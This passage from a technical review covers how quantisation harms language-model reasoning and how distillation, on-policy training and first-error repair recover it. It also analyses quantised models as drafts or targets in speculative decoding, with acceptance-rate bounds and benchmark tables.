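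Distillation was also tolerant of poor training text. Using only correct solutions made little difference, and training on code alone restored AceReason's AIME 2025 score as well as training on mathematics and code together did. Training on random tokens left the model about as good as it had been before. The 2-bit Qwen3-4B, by contrast, learned mathematics but couldn't program. This is probably because NVFP4 had lowered AceReason's scores by only a few points in each subject, leaving its abilities mostly intact, whereas the 2-bit model had to relearn them from whatever the training text covered.

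Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Matching*, found a difference in accuracy that output KL did not obviously explain. They distilled Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 into an NVFP4 version of itself, once with the KL loss alone and once with an added term that kept the internal activations similar to the original's. Both runs brought validation KL below 0.04 nats after about the same number of steps (4,500 and 4,350). On AIME 2025, the original model scored 79.6% and the quantised model scored 62.9% before distillation, 68.5% after distillation with KL alone, and 72.3% with the added term.

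The paper doesn't give the final KL of either version, so the better one may have ended up closer to the original. Internal similarity can't be the whole explanation. The paper measures it by comparing which tokens have similar activations in each model, with 1 meaning the same pattern. In the last layer, the untrained version scored 0.99 and the KL-only version 0.86, although the KL-only version was more accurate.

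### Matching on text the quantised model writes itself

All these runs reduced KL on text that the quantised model had not written, but in use the model continues its own text. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how much this difference matters below 3 bits. They distilled three small Qwen3 models on fixed text at 2.79 and 1.88 bits per weight. The models recovered 86% of the originals' performance on tests that only compare the probabilities of given answers, but 56% on GSM8K and 27% on MATH-500, where models write out their own solutions. The 2.79-bit version of the smallest model ran out of tokens on 95% of the MATH-500 problems tested, compared with 27% for the original, and 70% of its answers ended in repetition, compared with 12%.

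In the second stage of training, the quantised model writes an answer and the original supplies its own probabilities at every position in that answer. The loss is the swapped KL, $\sum_i q_i \ln(q_i/p_i)$, whose heavier penalty for tokens that the original considers unlikely should discourage loops, unless the original would also repeat itself there. For Qwen3-1.7B at 2.79 bits, the MATH-500 scores were:

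- 20.6% after the first stage
- 23.2% after further distillation on answers that the original had written
- 45.6% after the same number of steps on the quantised model's own answers
- 54.4% for the 16-bit original

Chen and colleagues found that a quantised model did better when trained on its own answers in all 16 comparisons, across two models, two bit-widths and four benchmarks. However, they also rewarded correct answers when training this way, so the gain can't be attributed to the training text alone.

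*Right On Q* comes closer to isolating the effect of training on a model's own answers, because it uses no rewards. Its loss mixes the two directions of KL, giving more weight to ordinary KL for tokens to which the quantised model assigns too little probability and to swapped KL for tokens to which it assigns too much. A 2-bit Qwen3-1.7B scored 61.0% on MATH-500 after distillation with this loss on fixed answers and 69.4% after the same amount of distillation on its own answers. The prompts differed between the two runs, which may account for part of the 8.4-point gap. Changing the loss formula made less difference. In a separate comparison on the model's own answers, ordinary KL gave 66.2%, swapped KL 63.0% and the mixture 67.2%. The full method also cut repetitive failures to 2.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 11.4% or more for methods trained on fixed answers.

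### Repairing the first faulty step

*Quantization Meets Reasoning* looks for the step at which a solution first goes wrong and trains the quantised model on what should have come next. It does not compare the quantised model's probabilities with the original's. The tests cover seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

First, the researchers trained both the original and quantised models to write numbered steps. They then collected problems that the original solved and the quantised version didn't. Five language models judged where each failed solution first went wrong and what kind of error it was, and people settled the disputed cases. A larger model then wrote a correct continuation from the point of the first error. Each training example pairs the incorrect continuation with the correct one, and direct preference optimisation makes the correct one more likely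 relative to the incorrect one. Training needed as few as 332 examples and three to five minutes on one graphics card.

In the 4-bit versions of all seven models combined, 37% of first errors were errors of method or execution, such as a misapplied rule or a wrong sum, compared with 25% for the originals. Conceptual errors remained by far the largest group, at 62% for the 4-bit versions and 61% for the originals. These counts do not fully support the paper's claim that quantisation mainly adds errors of method and execution. The comparison is also uneven, because the originals' errors come from problems they could not solve, while the quantised models' errors come from problems the originals could solve. Errors of this kind probably make up more of the failures on easier problems even without quantisation.

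Across the 14 combinations of model and quantiser, repair raised the average MATH-500 score from 25.4% to 29.6%, level with the originals' 29.5%. The average GSM8K score rose less, from 58.7% to 60.5%, and remained below the originals' 63.3%. Qwen2.5-0.5B hardly recovered, and its 4-bit GPTQ version still scored about half as high as the original on MATH-500.

A control experiment on two 3B models gives the best evidence that the position of the correction matters. The scores average the AWQ and GPTQ versions of both models:

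| Training examples | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 29.1 |
| Random problems, complete solutions | 32.3 |
| Failed problems, complete solutions | 23.7 |
| Failed problems, continued from the first faulty step | 37.2 |
| 16-bit originals, for comparison | 35.7 |

Training on random problems produced about two fifths of the gain, so part of the repair is extra training in mathematics. Because the original models didn't get that training, the repaired models' higher score doesn't mean they lost nothing to quantisation.

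A bigger problem is that the unquantised Qwen2.5-7B scores only 41.6% on MATH-500 in the repair experiment. Elsewhere the paper gives the same model 72.5% on the full MATH test, which has similar problems, and its 4-bit versions about 70%. If the training in numbered steps caused this drop, it lowered accuracy far more than 4-bit quantisation did, and the repair only brought the quantised models back to the level of an already weakened original. The researchers tested the repair only on 4-bit weights, so it may not work on models as badly damaged as the 2-bit ones.

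### Average divergence and decisive tokens

The effect of partly reducing KL depends on where in the text the reduction happens. Suppose the original model gives "So" and "Thus" a probability of 50% each, and the quantised model gives them 60% and 40%. The KL is 0.020 nats, and the solution is no worse. Now suppose the original gives the correct digit a probability of 99.9% and the quantised model gives it 98%. The KL is lower, at about 0.016 nats, but over 100 such digits the chance of writing them all correctly falls from 90% to 13%.

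Lotfi and colleagues found that KL is highest at words such as "Wait" and lowest at digits. Training that minimises average KL can therefore reduce it most by improving the match at those words, even where they make no difference to the answer. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2026 paper *ReQAT* examined how errors at low-entropy tokens, where the model is nearly certain, spread along a chain of thought. These tokens contribute least to the average.

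Lowering KL seems to improve reasoning when the training text resembles the reasoning the model will have to do, most clearly when the model itself wrote that text. The size of the KL reduction poorly predicts how much reasoning improves, which fits the idea that a few decisive tokens matter more than the average. The repair experiment also supports this idea but doesn't prove it, because its examples changed both who wrote the correct text and where the correction began. A cleaner test would compare applying the same KL loss only at the first faulty steps with applying it at an equal number of random positions, but none of these papers reports one.

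## A quantised model as the draft in speculative decoding

A quantised model that reasons badly can still be useful as the draft model in speculative decoding. The draft model quickly proposes several tokens, and the slower target model, whose output the user wants, checks them all in one pass. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) used this method to make T5-XXL two to three times as fast without changing its outputs. The draft is often a much smaller model, but it can also be a quantised copy of the target. The time saved depends on how often the draft's tokens pass the check, and therefore on how far apart the two models' probabilities are.

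### Drafting, checking and resampling

With a draft length of four, one round goes as follows:

1. The draft model writes four tokens one after another, sampling each from its own probabilities $q$.
2. The target model reads all four in a single pass, which gives its probabilities $p$ at each of those positions and at the next one.
3. The program goes through the drafted tokens in order and keeps token $x$ with probability $\min(1, p_x/q_x)$. It always keeps a token that the target considers at least as likely as the draft does. If the target gives the token half the draft's probability, it keeps it half the time.
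4. At the first rejection, the program discards that token and all later ones. It samples a replacement with probabilities proportional to $\max(0, p_i - q_i)$, the amounts by which the target's probabilities exceed the draft's.
5. If it keeps all four, it samples a fifth token from the target's probabilities.

Each round therefore adds between one and five tokens. The check is quick because the processor reads the target's weights once, however many tokens it checks. Georganas, Kalamkar and colleagues (2025) found in *ML-SpecQD* that on an Intel desktop processor the matrix multiplications for eight tokens took about as long as those for one.

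The replacement rule is what keeps the target's distribution intact. Token $x$ can enter the text in two ways. The draft may propose it and the program keep it, which has probability $q_x \min(1, p_x/q_x) = \min(p_x, q_x)$. Or the program may reject the drafted token, with total probability $R$, and choose $x$ as the replacement. The target's excesses, $p_i - \min(p_i, q_i)$, also add up to $R$, so the two routes together give

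$$\min(p_x, q_x) + R \cdot \frac{p_x - \min(p_x, q_x)}{R} = p_x.$$

In the earlier three-token example, the target's probabilities were 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and the draft's were 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12. The draft proposes the first token 60% of the time, and the program always keeps it. It proposes the second 28% of the time, and the program keeps it in 71% of those cases (0.20/0.28), so the second token is output 20% of the time. By the same rule, the third is output 10% of the time. In the remaining 10% of cases, the program replaces the rejected token with the first one, the only token to which the target gives a higher probability than the draft does. This raises the first token's share from 60% to 70%.

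Many programs use greedy decoding instead. The draft proposes its most likely token, and the program keeps that token only if it is also the target's most likely token. The output is then the same text that the target would generate by greedy decoding on its own.

### Acceptance and total variation distance

Adding up $\min(p_i, q_i)$ over the whole vocabulary gives the acceptance rate $\alpha$, the probability that the program keeps a drafted token. For any two numbers, $|p_i - q_i| = p_i + q_i - 2\min(p_i, q_i)$. Since both sets of probabilities sum to 1, $\sum_i |p_i - q_i| = 2 - 2\alpha$, and so

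$$\alpha = \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| = 1 - \mathrm{TV}(p, q).$$

In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.90. Qamar and colleagues proposed total variation as a general measure of the damage from quantisation. In speculative decoding, total variation equals the probability that the program rejects a drafted token.

With greedy decoding, the acceptance rate equals top-1 agreement. It is 100% in the example because both models rank the same token first. Sampling and greedy decoding can have very different acceptance rates at a single position. If the target gives two tokens probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40 and the draft swaps them, sampling accepts 99% of drafted tokens and greedy decoding accepts none. Averaged over a text, the two rates are usually close, since Felicio found that the share of changed top tokens was typically 1.05 times the total variation.

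If every position has the same acceptance rate, the program keeps at least $k$ drafted tokens with probability $\alpha^k$. Counting the extra token from the target, a check of $N$ drafted tokens yields on average

$$1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots + \alpha^N = \frac{1 - \alpha^{N+1}}{1 - \alpha}.$$

At 0.90 with four drafted tokens, that is 4.1 tokens per check.

Many papers use "acceptance rate" for something else, the share of all drafted tokens that end up in the text. This share is lower, because one rejection also discards every token after it. At $\alpha = 0.90$, the program keeps on average 3.1 of four drafted tokens, or 77%. Tiwari, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *QuantSpec*, varied the draft length for a Llama 2 7B model continuing books, with a draft that used 4-bit weights:

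| Drafted tokens per check | Share kept | Expected share if every position had a rate of 91.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| 2 | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 83.2% | 81.3% |
| 6 | 77.1% | 75.1% |

The draft's later tokens are no worse than its first, and the share falls by 15 points entirely because speculative decoding discards the drafted tokens that follow a rejection. Shares from different papers are therefore comparable only at the same draft length.

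The software can also change the acceptance rate. *LK Losses* (Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version of vLLM used in its tests always drafted the most likely token, even when the target was sampling. This in effect puts all the draft's probability on one token, so the acceptance rate under the exact rule is the target's probability for that token. In the three-token example, the acceptance rate would fall from 0.90 to 0.70. Samarin's team corrected this for their tests, and later versions of vLLM support proper sampling.

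### What a KL divergence guarantees

Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is never more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. It follows that

$$\alpha \ge 1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)/2}.$$

The three-token example has a KL of 0.022 nats, which guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 0.894, just below the true 0.90. The inequality also holds for averages over a text, because the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average. A published KL divergence therefore gives a minimum acceptance rate for the file if it serves as the draft for its own 16-bit original. For Unsloth's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B files, the minimums are:

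| Version | Bits per weight | Mean KL (nats) | Minimum acceptance when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_K_XL | 8.9 | 0.0026 | 96% |
| Q5_K_XL | 5.8 | 0.0069 | 94% |
| Q4_K_M | 4.6 | 0.0192 | 90% |
| Q3_K_XL | 4.0 | 0.0308 | 88% |
| Q2_K_XL | 3.0 | 0.0970 | 78% |
| IQ2_XXS | 2.3 | 0.1846 | 70% |

Real acceptance rates are probably higher than the minimum implied by the KL divergence. llama.cpp's Q4_K_M version of Llama 3 8B has a mean KL of 0.031, which guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 88%, but its top token matches the original model's at 92% of positions.

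KL on fixed text is much better suited to judging a draft model than to predicting reasoning accuracy. On fixed text, the quantised model never has to continue from its own mistakes. A draft model is in nearly the same situation because, after each check, it continues from text that follows the target's distribution, with at most a few unchecked tokens of its own. The most relevant test text would be the target's own answers to the kind of prompt the system will receive.

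### Why a high KL can go with high acceptance

Pinsker's inequality gives only a lower bound on the acceptance rate, so a high KL divergence does not imply a low acceptance rate. If the draft's probabilities were 0.75, 0.249 and 0.001, the KL divergence would be 0.37 nats, about 16 times as high as before. The acceptance rate would still be 0.901, although the inequality would guarantee only 0.57. Almost all of the KL divergence comes from the third token, to which the draft assigns almost no probability. This can lower the acceptance rate by at most 0.10, the target model's probability for that token.

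Some draft models work despite an infinite KL. EAGLE-3, a widely used design for small draft models, can propose only tokens from a shortened list. Samarin and colleagues point out that every token missing from the list makes the KL infinite but reduces acceptance only by that token's probability under the target.

Samarin and colleagues also show that minimising KL need not maximise acceptance. In a toy problem, they fitted a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. The curve with the lowest KL had an acceptance rate of 50.2%, and the one with the lowest total variation had 60.2%. They then trained small drafts for six language models with 8 to 685 billion parameters. Their loss begins mainly as KL and shifts towards total variation as acceptance improves. Compared with training on KL alone, it raised the average number of tokens per check by 3.5% to 8.2% when sampling, but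 by less than 2% with greedy decoding. (Total variation alone did much worse than KL, because its gradient almost vanishes while the draft is still far from the target.)

These drafts typically have 1% to 5% of the target's parameters, so they can't match it closely. A quantised copy of the target starts much closer. Felicio's comparison showed that KL divergence reliably ranks copies of one model by the share of top tokens that change, which is the rejection rate under greedy decoding.

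For greedy decoding, Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, worked out exactly how much KL it takes to cause a rejection. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the target's two highest probabilities at some position. The smallest change that could alter the top token moves both to their average, and its KL divergence is

$$K = p_1 \ln\frac{2p_1}{p_1 + p_2} + p_2 \ln\frac{2p_2}{p_1 + p_2}.$$

Any draft with a KL below $K$ must have the same top token as the target model. In the three-token example $K$ is 0.147 nats, so a KL of 0.022 guarantees acceptance. A KL above $K$ makes rejection possible but not certain. The altered draft has a KL of 0.37, and its top token is still the same.

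The threshold is never more than $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, and it shrinks towards zero as the top two tokens get closer in probability. Sharma calculated it for two small Qwen3 models answering chat prompts. The median was 0.56 nats for the 1.7B model and 0.62 for the 4B, but at one position in twenty it was below about 0.007. Divergence tends to be highest where the original model's prediction is uncertain, and those positions also have low thresholds. So although a 4-bit model's mean KL of 0.02 would be below the threshold at most positions if it were spread evenly, comparing the mean with a typical threshold doesn't predict how many tokens will fail.

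### QSpec: the same weights at two activation precisions

In *QSPEC*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2024) built a system whose draft and target share one set of 4-bit weights. The draft also rounds its activations to 4 bits (W4A4), so the processor can use fast 4-bit arithmetic, while the target keeps 16-bit activations (W4A16). After each check, the program replaces the draft's cached values for the accepted tokens with the target's more precise ones. *QSPEC* reports that acceptance is about 20% lower without this step.

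The main tests used greedy decoding. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the quantiser Atom:

| Benchmark | 16-bit original | W4A16 alone | W4A4 alone | QSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 73.4 | 54.7 | 73.4 |
| MATH | 24.9 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 24.3 |
| HumanEval | 53.0 | 52.4 | 31.7 | 52.4 |
| MBPP | 42.5 | 42.0 | 33.0 | 40.5 |

QSpec matches its target's score on three of the four benchmarks. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the 1.5-point gap amounts to three problems out of 200, and its developers attribute such differences to non-deterministic arithmetic or tied probabilities. In a separate test on GSM8K, the draft scheme by itself scored 54.2, compared with 73.4 for the target.

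Yet most of the quantised draft's tokens pass the check. With six drafted tokens, the program kept about 74% of them, averaged over the benchmarks. If the acceptance rate was the same at every position, each token had about a 91.5% chance of passing once the tokens before it had passed. With three drafted tokens, the program kept between 82% and 89%, depending on the task and the quantiser.

The paper's acceptance rates don't all seem to measure the same thing. It reports 88.6% on MBPP in one test and 95.5% in another, apparently with three drafted tokens in both. The figures nearly agree if the lower one is the share of all drafted tokens accepted and the higher one is the acceptance rate at each position, since a rate of 94% at each position means that 89% of the tokens in three-token drafts are accepted.

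### How most tokens can match while the reasoning fails

Zhao's team compared the two schemes on GSM8K. W4A16 generated the solutions, and W4A4 then predicted each token in them from the tokens before it. Both schemes gave most tokens a probability above 80%, and they rarely disagreed. The team suggests that a few important differences set off a "snowball effect", because each step builds on earlier steps.

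A rough calculation suggests that only about one in 40 disagreements between the schemes would have to ruin a solution to explain W4A4's lower accuracy. Suppose a solution has 150 tokens and the schemes disagree on 8.5% of them, or about 13. If each disagreement independently had a 2.4% chance of ruining a solution that would otherwise have been right, about 74% of those solutions would still be right. That matches the share of the target's accuracy that W4A4 keeps (54.2 out of 73.4). This ignores solutions that a disagreement rescues.

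QSpec replaces any draft token that the target disagrees with, including one that would have ruined the answer. If the draft writes 126 where the target would have written 120, the draft continues from 120. Running alone, W4A4 has to continue from 126. It also relies on cached values computed at low precision for the entire text, while in QSpec only the last few tokens have such values. The 91.5% agreement is therefore probably higher than W4A4 would achieve on its own, even before its first mistake.

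An acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the draft would reason alone. Zhao and colleagues also ran QSpec with R1-Qwen-14B, one of the distilled reasoning models in the 2025 study by Liu and colleagues. Its average acceptance rate over 13 datasets was 93.5%, and the highest was 97.9%, on AIME problems. In the 2025 study, quantised models often lost the most points on AIME. Long mathematical reasoning contains many tokens that are nearly certain, which raises acceptance. But in a solution of 10,000 tokens, a rejection rate of 2% still means about 200 disagreements, and one wrong number can make the final answer wrong.

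QSpec's speed gains depend heavily on the number of simultaneous requests, the baseline and the software. When serving 8 to 32 requests at once, it averaged 1.38 times the tokens per second of W4A16. However, W4A16 was slower than the unquantised model in the software used for these tests. For a 7B model answering eight GSM8K requests at a time, QSpec was 1.54 times as fast as W4A16 but only 1.19 times as fast as the 16-bit original. With a single request it was slower than W4A16 (51 tokens per second against 60), because the draft and the target read the same weights and reading them takes most of the time. A version built into vLLM did gain about a third in speed with single requests.

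### 4-bit drafts for 16-bit and 8-bit targets

QSpec uses the same weights for drafting and verification, so its acceptance rate reflects only the effect of quantising activations. In other systems, quantising the weights affects the acceptance rate similarly.

Georganas and colleagues, at Intel, use the simplest possible draft. They convert the target's BF16 weights directly to MXFP4, with no calibration or training. (The fastest version of their program also rounds the draft's activations to 8 bits.) The copy adds about a quarter to the memory needed for the weights. They compared it with small, separately trained drafts, using greedy decoding and up to eight drafted tokens:

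| Target | Draft | Share of tokens kept | Speed relative to the target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, answering questions | MXFP4 copy | 71.2% | 1.86× |
| | 68-million-parameter model | 41.7% | 1.81× |
| | Both | – | 2.22× |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, programming | MXFP4 copy | about 91% | 2.03× |
| | 0.5-billion-parameter model | about 62% | 2.64× |
| | Both | – | 2.72× |

In the rows marked "Both", the small model drafts for the 4-bit copy, which drafts for the 16-bit target. The two MXFP4 copies have the same precision, but their shares differ by 20 points. Code is probably more predictable than prose answers, but the models also differ, so the test can't separate the effect of the task from that of the model.

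Tiwari and colleagues designed their system for long documents, where the attention cache can take longer to read than the weights. The draft uses 4-bit weights and a 4-bit cache. The target uses 16-bit weights and an 8-bit cache. Each 8-bit value consists of the draft's 4 bits plus 4 more that refine them, so the two models need only one cache. The system keeps cache entries for at least the most recent 128 tokens at full precision, partly to improve acceptance. At the best draft length for each task, the target accepted between 90% and 94% of drafted tokens, for texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each figure comes from ten examples of at most 90 generated tokens, so differences of one or two percentage points may be due to chance.

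Rounding the cache also lowered the acceptance rate less than leaving out parts of it. On summaries of legal documents with 8,000 tokens of context, the target model accepted 91% of the tokens from Tiwari and colleagues' draft but 56% from a draft that kept only a quarter of the cache entries, even though the latter drafted only one token at a time.

*BitNest* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these systems, applies the same idea to the weights. It first quantises the model to 4 bits with GPTQ, then stores each weight's rounding error in 4 more bits. If $q_4$ is the 4-bit code, $q_r$ the correction and $s$ the quantisation step, the draft uses the weight $q_4 s$ and the target uses $(16 q_4 + q_r)\,s/16$. The draft therefore takes no extra memory. The program stores the two sets of bits separately so that drafting reads only half the data. Across four models of 7 to 8 billion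 parameters and six kinds of text, the average acceptance rate was 95.2%.

That target is itself an 8-bit model, so the output follows the 8-bit model's distribution, not the 16-bit original's. The loss in accuracy appears small. Llama-3-8B scored 49.8% on GSM8K in 8 bits, compared with 50.1% in 16 bits.

The table below compares the results. The last column gives an estimate of the acceptance rate per position, calculated from the share kept by assuming the rate is the same at every position.

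| System | Draft | Target | Drafted tokens | Share kept | Estimated rate per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3 models | W4A4 | W4A16 | 6 | 74% | 91–92% |
| Georganas and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | MXFP4 | BF16 | 8 | 71% | 92% |
| Georganas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | MXFP4 | BF16 | 8 | 91% | 98% |
| Tiwari and colleagues, Llama 2 7B, books | 4-bit weights and cache | 16-bit weights, 8-bit cache | 6 | 77% | 93% |
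| Yang and colleagues, four models | W4A8 | W8A8 | – | 95% | – |

The estimates for Georganas and colleagues are probably a little high, because their program stops drafting early when the draft model has low confidence in its next token. Even so, accepted shares of 71% to 91% correspond to per-position acceptance rates of 91% to 98%. These rates are consistent with the minimum of about 90% that Pinsker's inequality gives for a typical 4-bit file, and with the 92% top-1 agreement for llama.cpp's 4-bit Llama 3.

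### Speed, and drafts below 4 bits

A high acceptance rate doesn't make a draft fast. Georganas and colleagues give a simple formula for the gain. If the draft is $S$ times as fast as the target and the program keeps $G$ of $N$ drafted tokens, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{G + 1}{1 + N/S}.$$

The numerator is the number of tokens gained per round, and the denominator is the time the round takes, measured in passes of the target. A 4-bit copy is at most about four times as fast as its 16-bit original, so the speed-up cannot exceed about four, even if the target accepts every token. This is why the 0.5-billion-parameter draft beat the MXFP4 copy on programming, although the target accepted far fewer of its tokens. Because MXFP4 cuts the amount of weight data read by a factor of 3.76, the formula predicts speed-ups of about 2.1 and 2.6 for the two MXFP4 copies, which is higher than the measured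 1.86 and 2.03.

None of the four systems was tested with a draft below 4 bits, and Georganas's team leaves 1- and 2-bit drafts to future work. They look worth testing under the formula. A 4-bit draft with an acceptance rate of 92% per position gives a speed-up of at most 2.2, with six or seven drafted tokens. Unsloth mentions a top-1 agreement of 77% in its advice on 1-bit files, which use about 1.8 bits per weight. If such a file ran nearly nine times as fast as the original, as its size implies, it could also give a speed-up of 2.2, with five drafted tokens. It would need less than half the memory of the 4-bit copy. The loops and empty answers that make such files unreliable by themselves would only waste some time if the file were used as a draft. In practice, formats this small take more work to decode, so the real gain would probably be lower.

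Quantising a draft that is already small achieves much less. *DFlash*, for example, is a design in which a small, separately trained network proposes a whole block of tokens at once. *NarrowSpec* (2026) reports tests of such drafts for a Qwen model, with the draft's weights and activations rounded to NVFP4:

| Width of the draft network | Speed-up from quantising it |
|---|---|
| Full | 1.07× |
| Half | 1.02× |
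| Quarter | 0.99× |

Quantisation reduced the accepted length by 2.3% to 3.4% at each width. Halving the width of the full-size draft worked better than quantising it, giving a 1.09× speed-up and a slightly longer accepted length. This is probably because a small draft takes up little of each round, so making it faster saves little time, while each rejected token still wastes part of a pass by the target.

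## A quantised target model with a separate draft model

A quantised copy of a model can also serve as the target, with a small, separately trained draft model proposing the tokens. This suits people who lack the memory for the 16-bit original. The output follows the quantised target's probabilities, so drafting can't restore any accuracy lost to quantisation. The target may also reject more tokens from a draft trained for the original. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Speculative Decoding Meets Quantization* that acceptance hardly fell, but drafting saved much less time.

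### Acceptance after quantising the target

Zhang's team tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct with EAGLE-2, the predecessor of EAGLE-3. EAGLE-2's draft model is a single Transformer layer that takes the target model's internal activations as input and reuses the target's output matrix. It builds a tree of alternative continuations rather than a single chain of tokens. The target checks the 60 most probable tokens in the tree (48 for the 70B model) in one pass and keeps the branch that matches its own predictions for the most tokens.

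Quantising the target therefore changes both the draft model's input and the output it has to match. Even so, the accepted length was almost the same with W8A8 and W4A16 targets as with a 16-bit target, and only slightly lower with W4A8.

The 8B model's accuracy fell more noticeably than the 70B model's. With 4-bit GPTQ weights, it dropped from 77.0% to 73.2% on GSM8K and from 61.6% to 53.1% on HumanEval, a loss of 14 of the 164 programming problems. Rotating the weights before rounding them reduced the HumanEval loss to six problems. Zhang and colleagues call W4A16 near-lossless, which fits the 70B model better. The 8B model's losses would not have shown up in the accepted length, which measures the draft model's agreement with the 4-bit target rather than with the original model.

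There is a simple limit on how far acceptance can fall if the draft reads only the text and not the target's activations. Total variation distance, which sets the acceptance rate, obeys the triangle inequality, so replacing the original's probabilities $p$ with the quantised model's $\hat p$ gives

$$\alpha_{\text{quantised}} \ge \alpha_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{TV}(p, \hat p).$$

For Unsloth's Q4_K_M file of Qwen3.5, with a mean KL of 0.0192 nats, the acceptance rate could fall by at most 10 percentage points.

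The actual fall should usually be much smaller, because a small draft model already disagrees with the target in many places, and quantisation moves some of the target's probabilities towards the draft's and others away. In the three-token example, the original model gave probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the quantised model gave 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12. A draft model that gives 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10 has an acceptance rate of 95% with either of them.

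The quantised target model's logits can also change slightly when the model checks several tokens at once. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) compared checking five tokens together with processing them one at a time, using quantised models on Apple's Metal graphics software. The logits differed by up to about 0.1, which was enough to swap the top two tokens when they were nearly tied. Greedy decoding can therefore produce different output with and without drafting, even when the input text and weights are the same and the acceptance rule is exact.

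### The cost of checking a draft

The speed formula from Georganas and colleagues assumes that a check takes as long as one ordinary step of the target. Zhang's team uses a formula without that assumption:

$$\frac{\text{time per token with drafting}}{\text{time per token without}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\frac{d\,T_d}{T_t} + \frac{T_v(n)}{T_t}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is the accepted length, $d$ the number of draft passes, $T_d$ the time for one draft pass, $T_t$ the time for one ordinary step of the target and $T_v(n)$ the time to check $n$ tokens. The expression in brackets is the time for a whole round, measured in ordinary steps. Drafting speeds up generation only if the accepted length is greater than this number of steps.

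On an Nvidia A100 graphics card, checking 60 tokens took less than 1.2 times as long as an ordinary decoding step with the 16-bit 8B model, but 1.8 times as long with the W4A16 version. The example below uses these two ratios, with assumed values for the accepted length and the draft times. It also assumes that the 4-bit target runs twice as fast as the original, which doubles the time of each draft pass relative to a target step.

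| | 16-bit target | 4-bit target |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one draft pass (assumed) | 0.05 steps | 0.10 steps |
| Cost of six draft passes | 0.3 steps | 0.6 steps |
| Cost of checking 60 tokens | 1.2 steps | 1.8 steps |
| Cost of the round | 1.5 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Accepted length (assumed) | 3.8 tokens | 3.8 tokens |
| Speed-up from drafting | 2.5× | 1.6× |

Two thirds of the extra time comes from checking and one third from drafting. The combination is still the fastest option in this example. It generates about 3.2 times as many tokens per second as the 16-bit model alone, compared with 2.5 times for drafting alone and 2 times for quantisation alone. In Zhang's measurements, the combination was also faster than either technique alone, except with the W4A16 8B model on an RTX 3090, a consumer card.

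The checking overhead rises because quantisation shortens the time the processor spends waiting for weights, which is the time drafting uses to check extra tokens. By Lin and colleagues' figures, an RTX 4090 with 16-bit weights could check roughly 165 tokens before the arithmetic took longer than reading the weights. With 4-bit weights, reading is four times as fast but the arithmetic is still 16-bit, so the limit falls to about 41 tokens.

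The A100 has a similar balance between arithmetic and memory speed, so a tree of 60 tokens is well within the limit at 16 bits and beyond it at 4. By this estimate, checking the tree at 4 bits takes 60/41, or about 1.5 steps, a little below the measured 1.8. The estimate also explains why W8A8 stayed below 1.2. W8A8 halves the data to read, but its 8-bit arithmetic is also twice as fast, so the limit is the same as at 16 bits.

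Zhang's team tested the explanation by halving the tree while keeping six draft passes. Drafting became less effective with the 16-bit target and more effective with the W4A16 one. A loss of acceptance can't explain the W4A16 improvement, since a smaller tree can only lower the accepted length.

Serving many users at once also uses up idle arithmetic capacity. *Towards Scalable Customization and Deployment of Multi-Agent Systems for Enterprise Applications* (Dashore, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a car-sales chatbot at the bank Capital One, built on a 10-billion-parameter model with an EAGLE draft. Under heavy load, replacing the draft tree with a single chain lowered the accepted length from 4.29 to 3.80 but raised throughput from 4.96 to 6.07 requests per second. At low load the chain was slightly slower. The target model was in 16 bits, so a busy server with a 4-bit target has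 two reasons to prefer short drafts, the load and the quantisation.

### Drafts that are cheaper to check

For the 4-bit 70B model, Zhang's team added a 4-bit Llama-3-8B between the EAGLE-2 draft and the target. EAGLE-2 drafts a tree of tokens, and the 8B model checks it and keeps one branch. After a few such rounds, the 8B model has a chain of at least six tokens, and the 70B model checks only that chain. The compute-heavy tree checks happen in a model with about a ninth as many weights as the target.

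The table gives averages over six kinds of task, including translation, mathematics and summarising. The speed-ups are relative to the 4-bit 70B model alone. Dividing the accepted length by the speed-up gives how long a round takes, as a multiple of the time that model needs to generate one token on its own.

| Draft for the 4-bit 70B target | Accepted length | Round cost (steps) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
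| EAGLE-2, 3 passes, 24 tokens checked | 3.25 | 1.55 | 2.10× |
| EAGLE-2, 4 passes, 32 tokens | 3.57 | 1.68 | 2.12× |
| EAGLE-2, 5 passes, 40 tokens | 3.73 | 2.01 | 1.86× |
| EAGLE-2, 6 passes, 48 tokens | 3.81 | 2.12 | 1.80× |
| 4-bit 8B model alone, 7 tokens | 5.09 | 2.20 | 2.31× |
| EAGLE-2, then the 4-bit 8B model | 5.28 | 1.90 | 2.78× |

EAGLE-2's original setting of six passes and 48 tokens is the slowest of its four settings but has the longest accepted length, so someone who tuned the draft by accepted length alone would choose it. Most of the extra time is added between 32 and 40 tokens, perhaps because the software processes tokens in fixed-size blocks.

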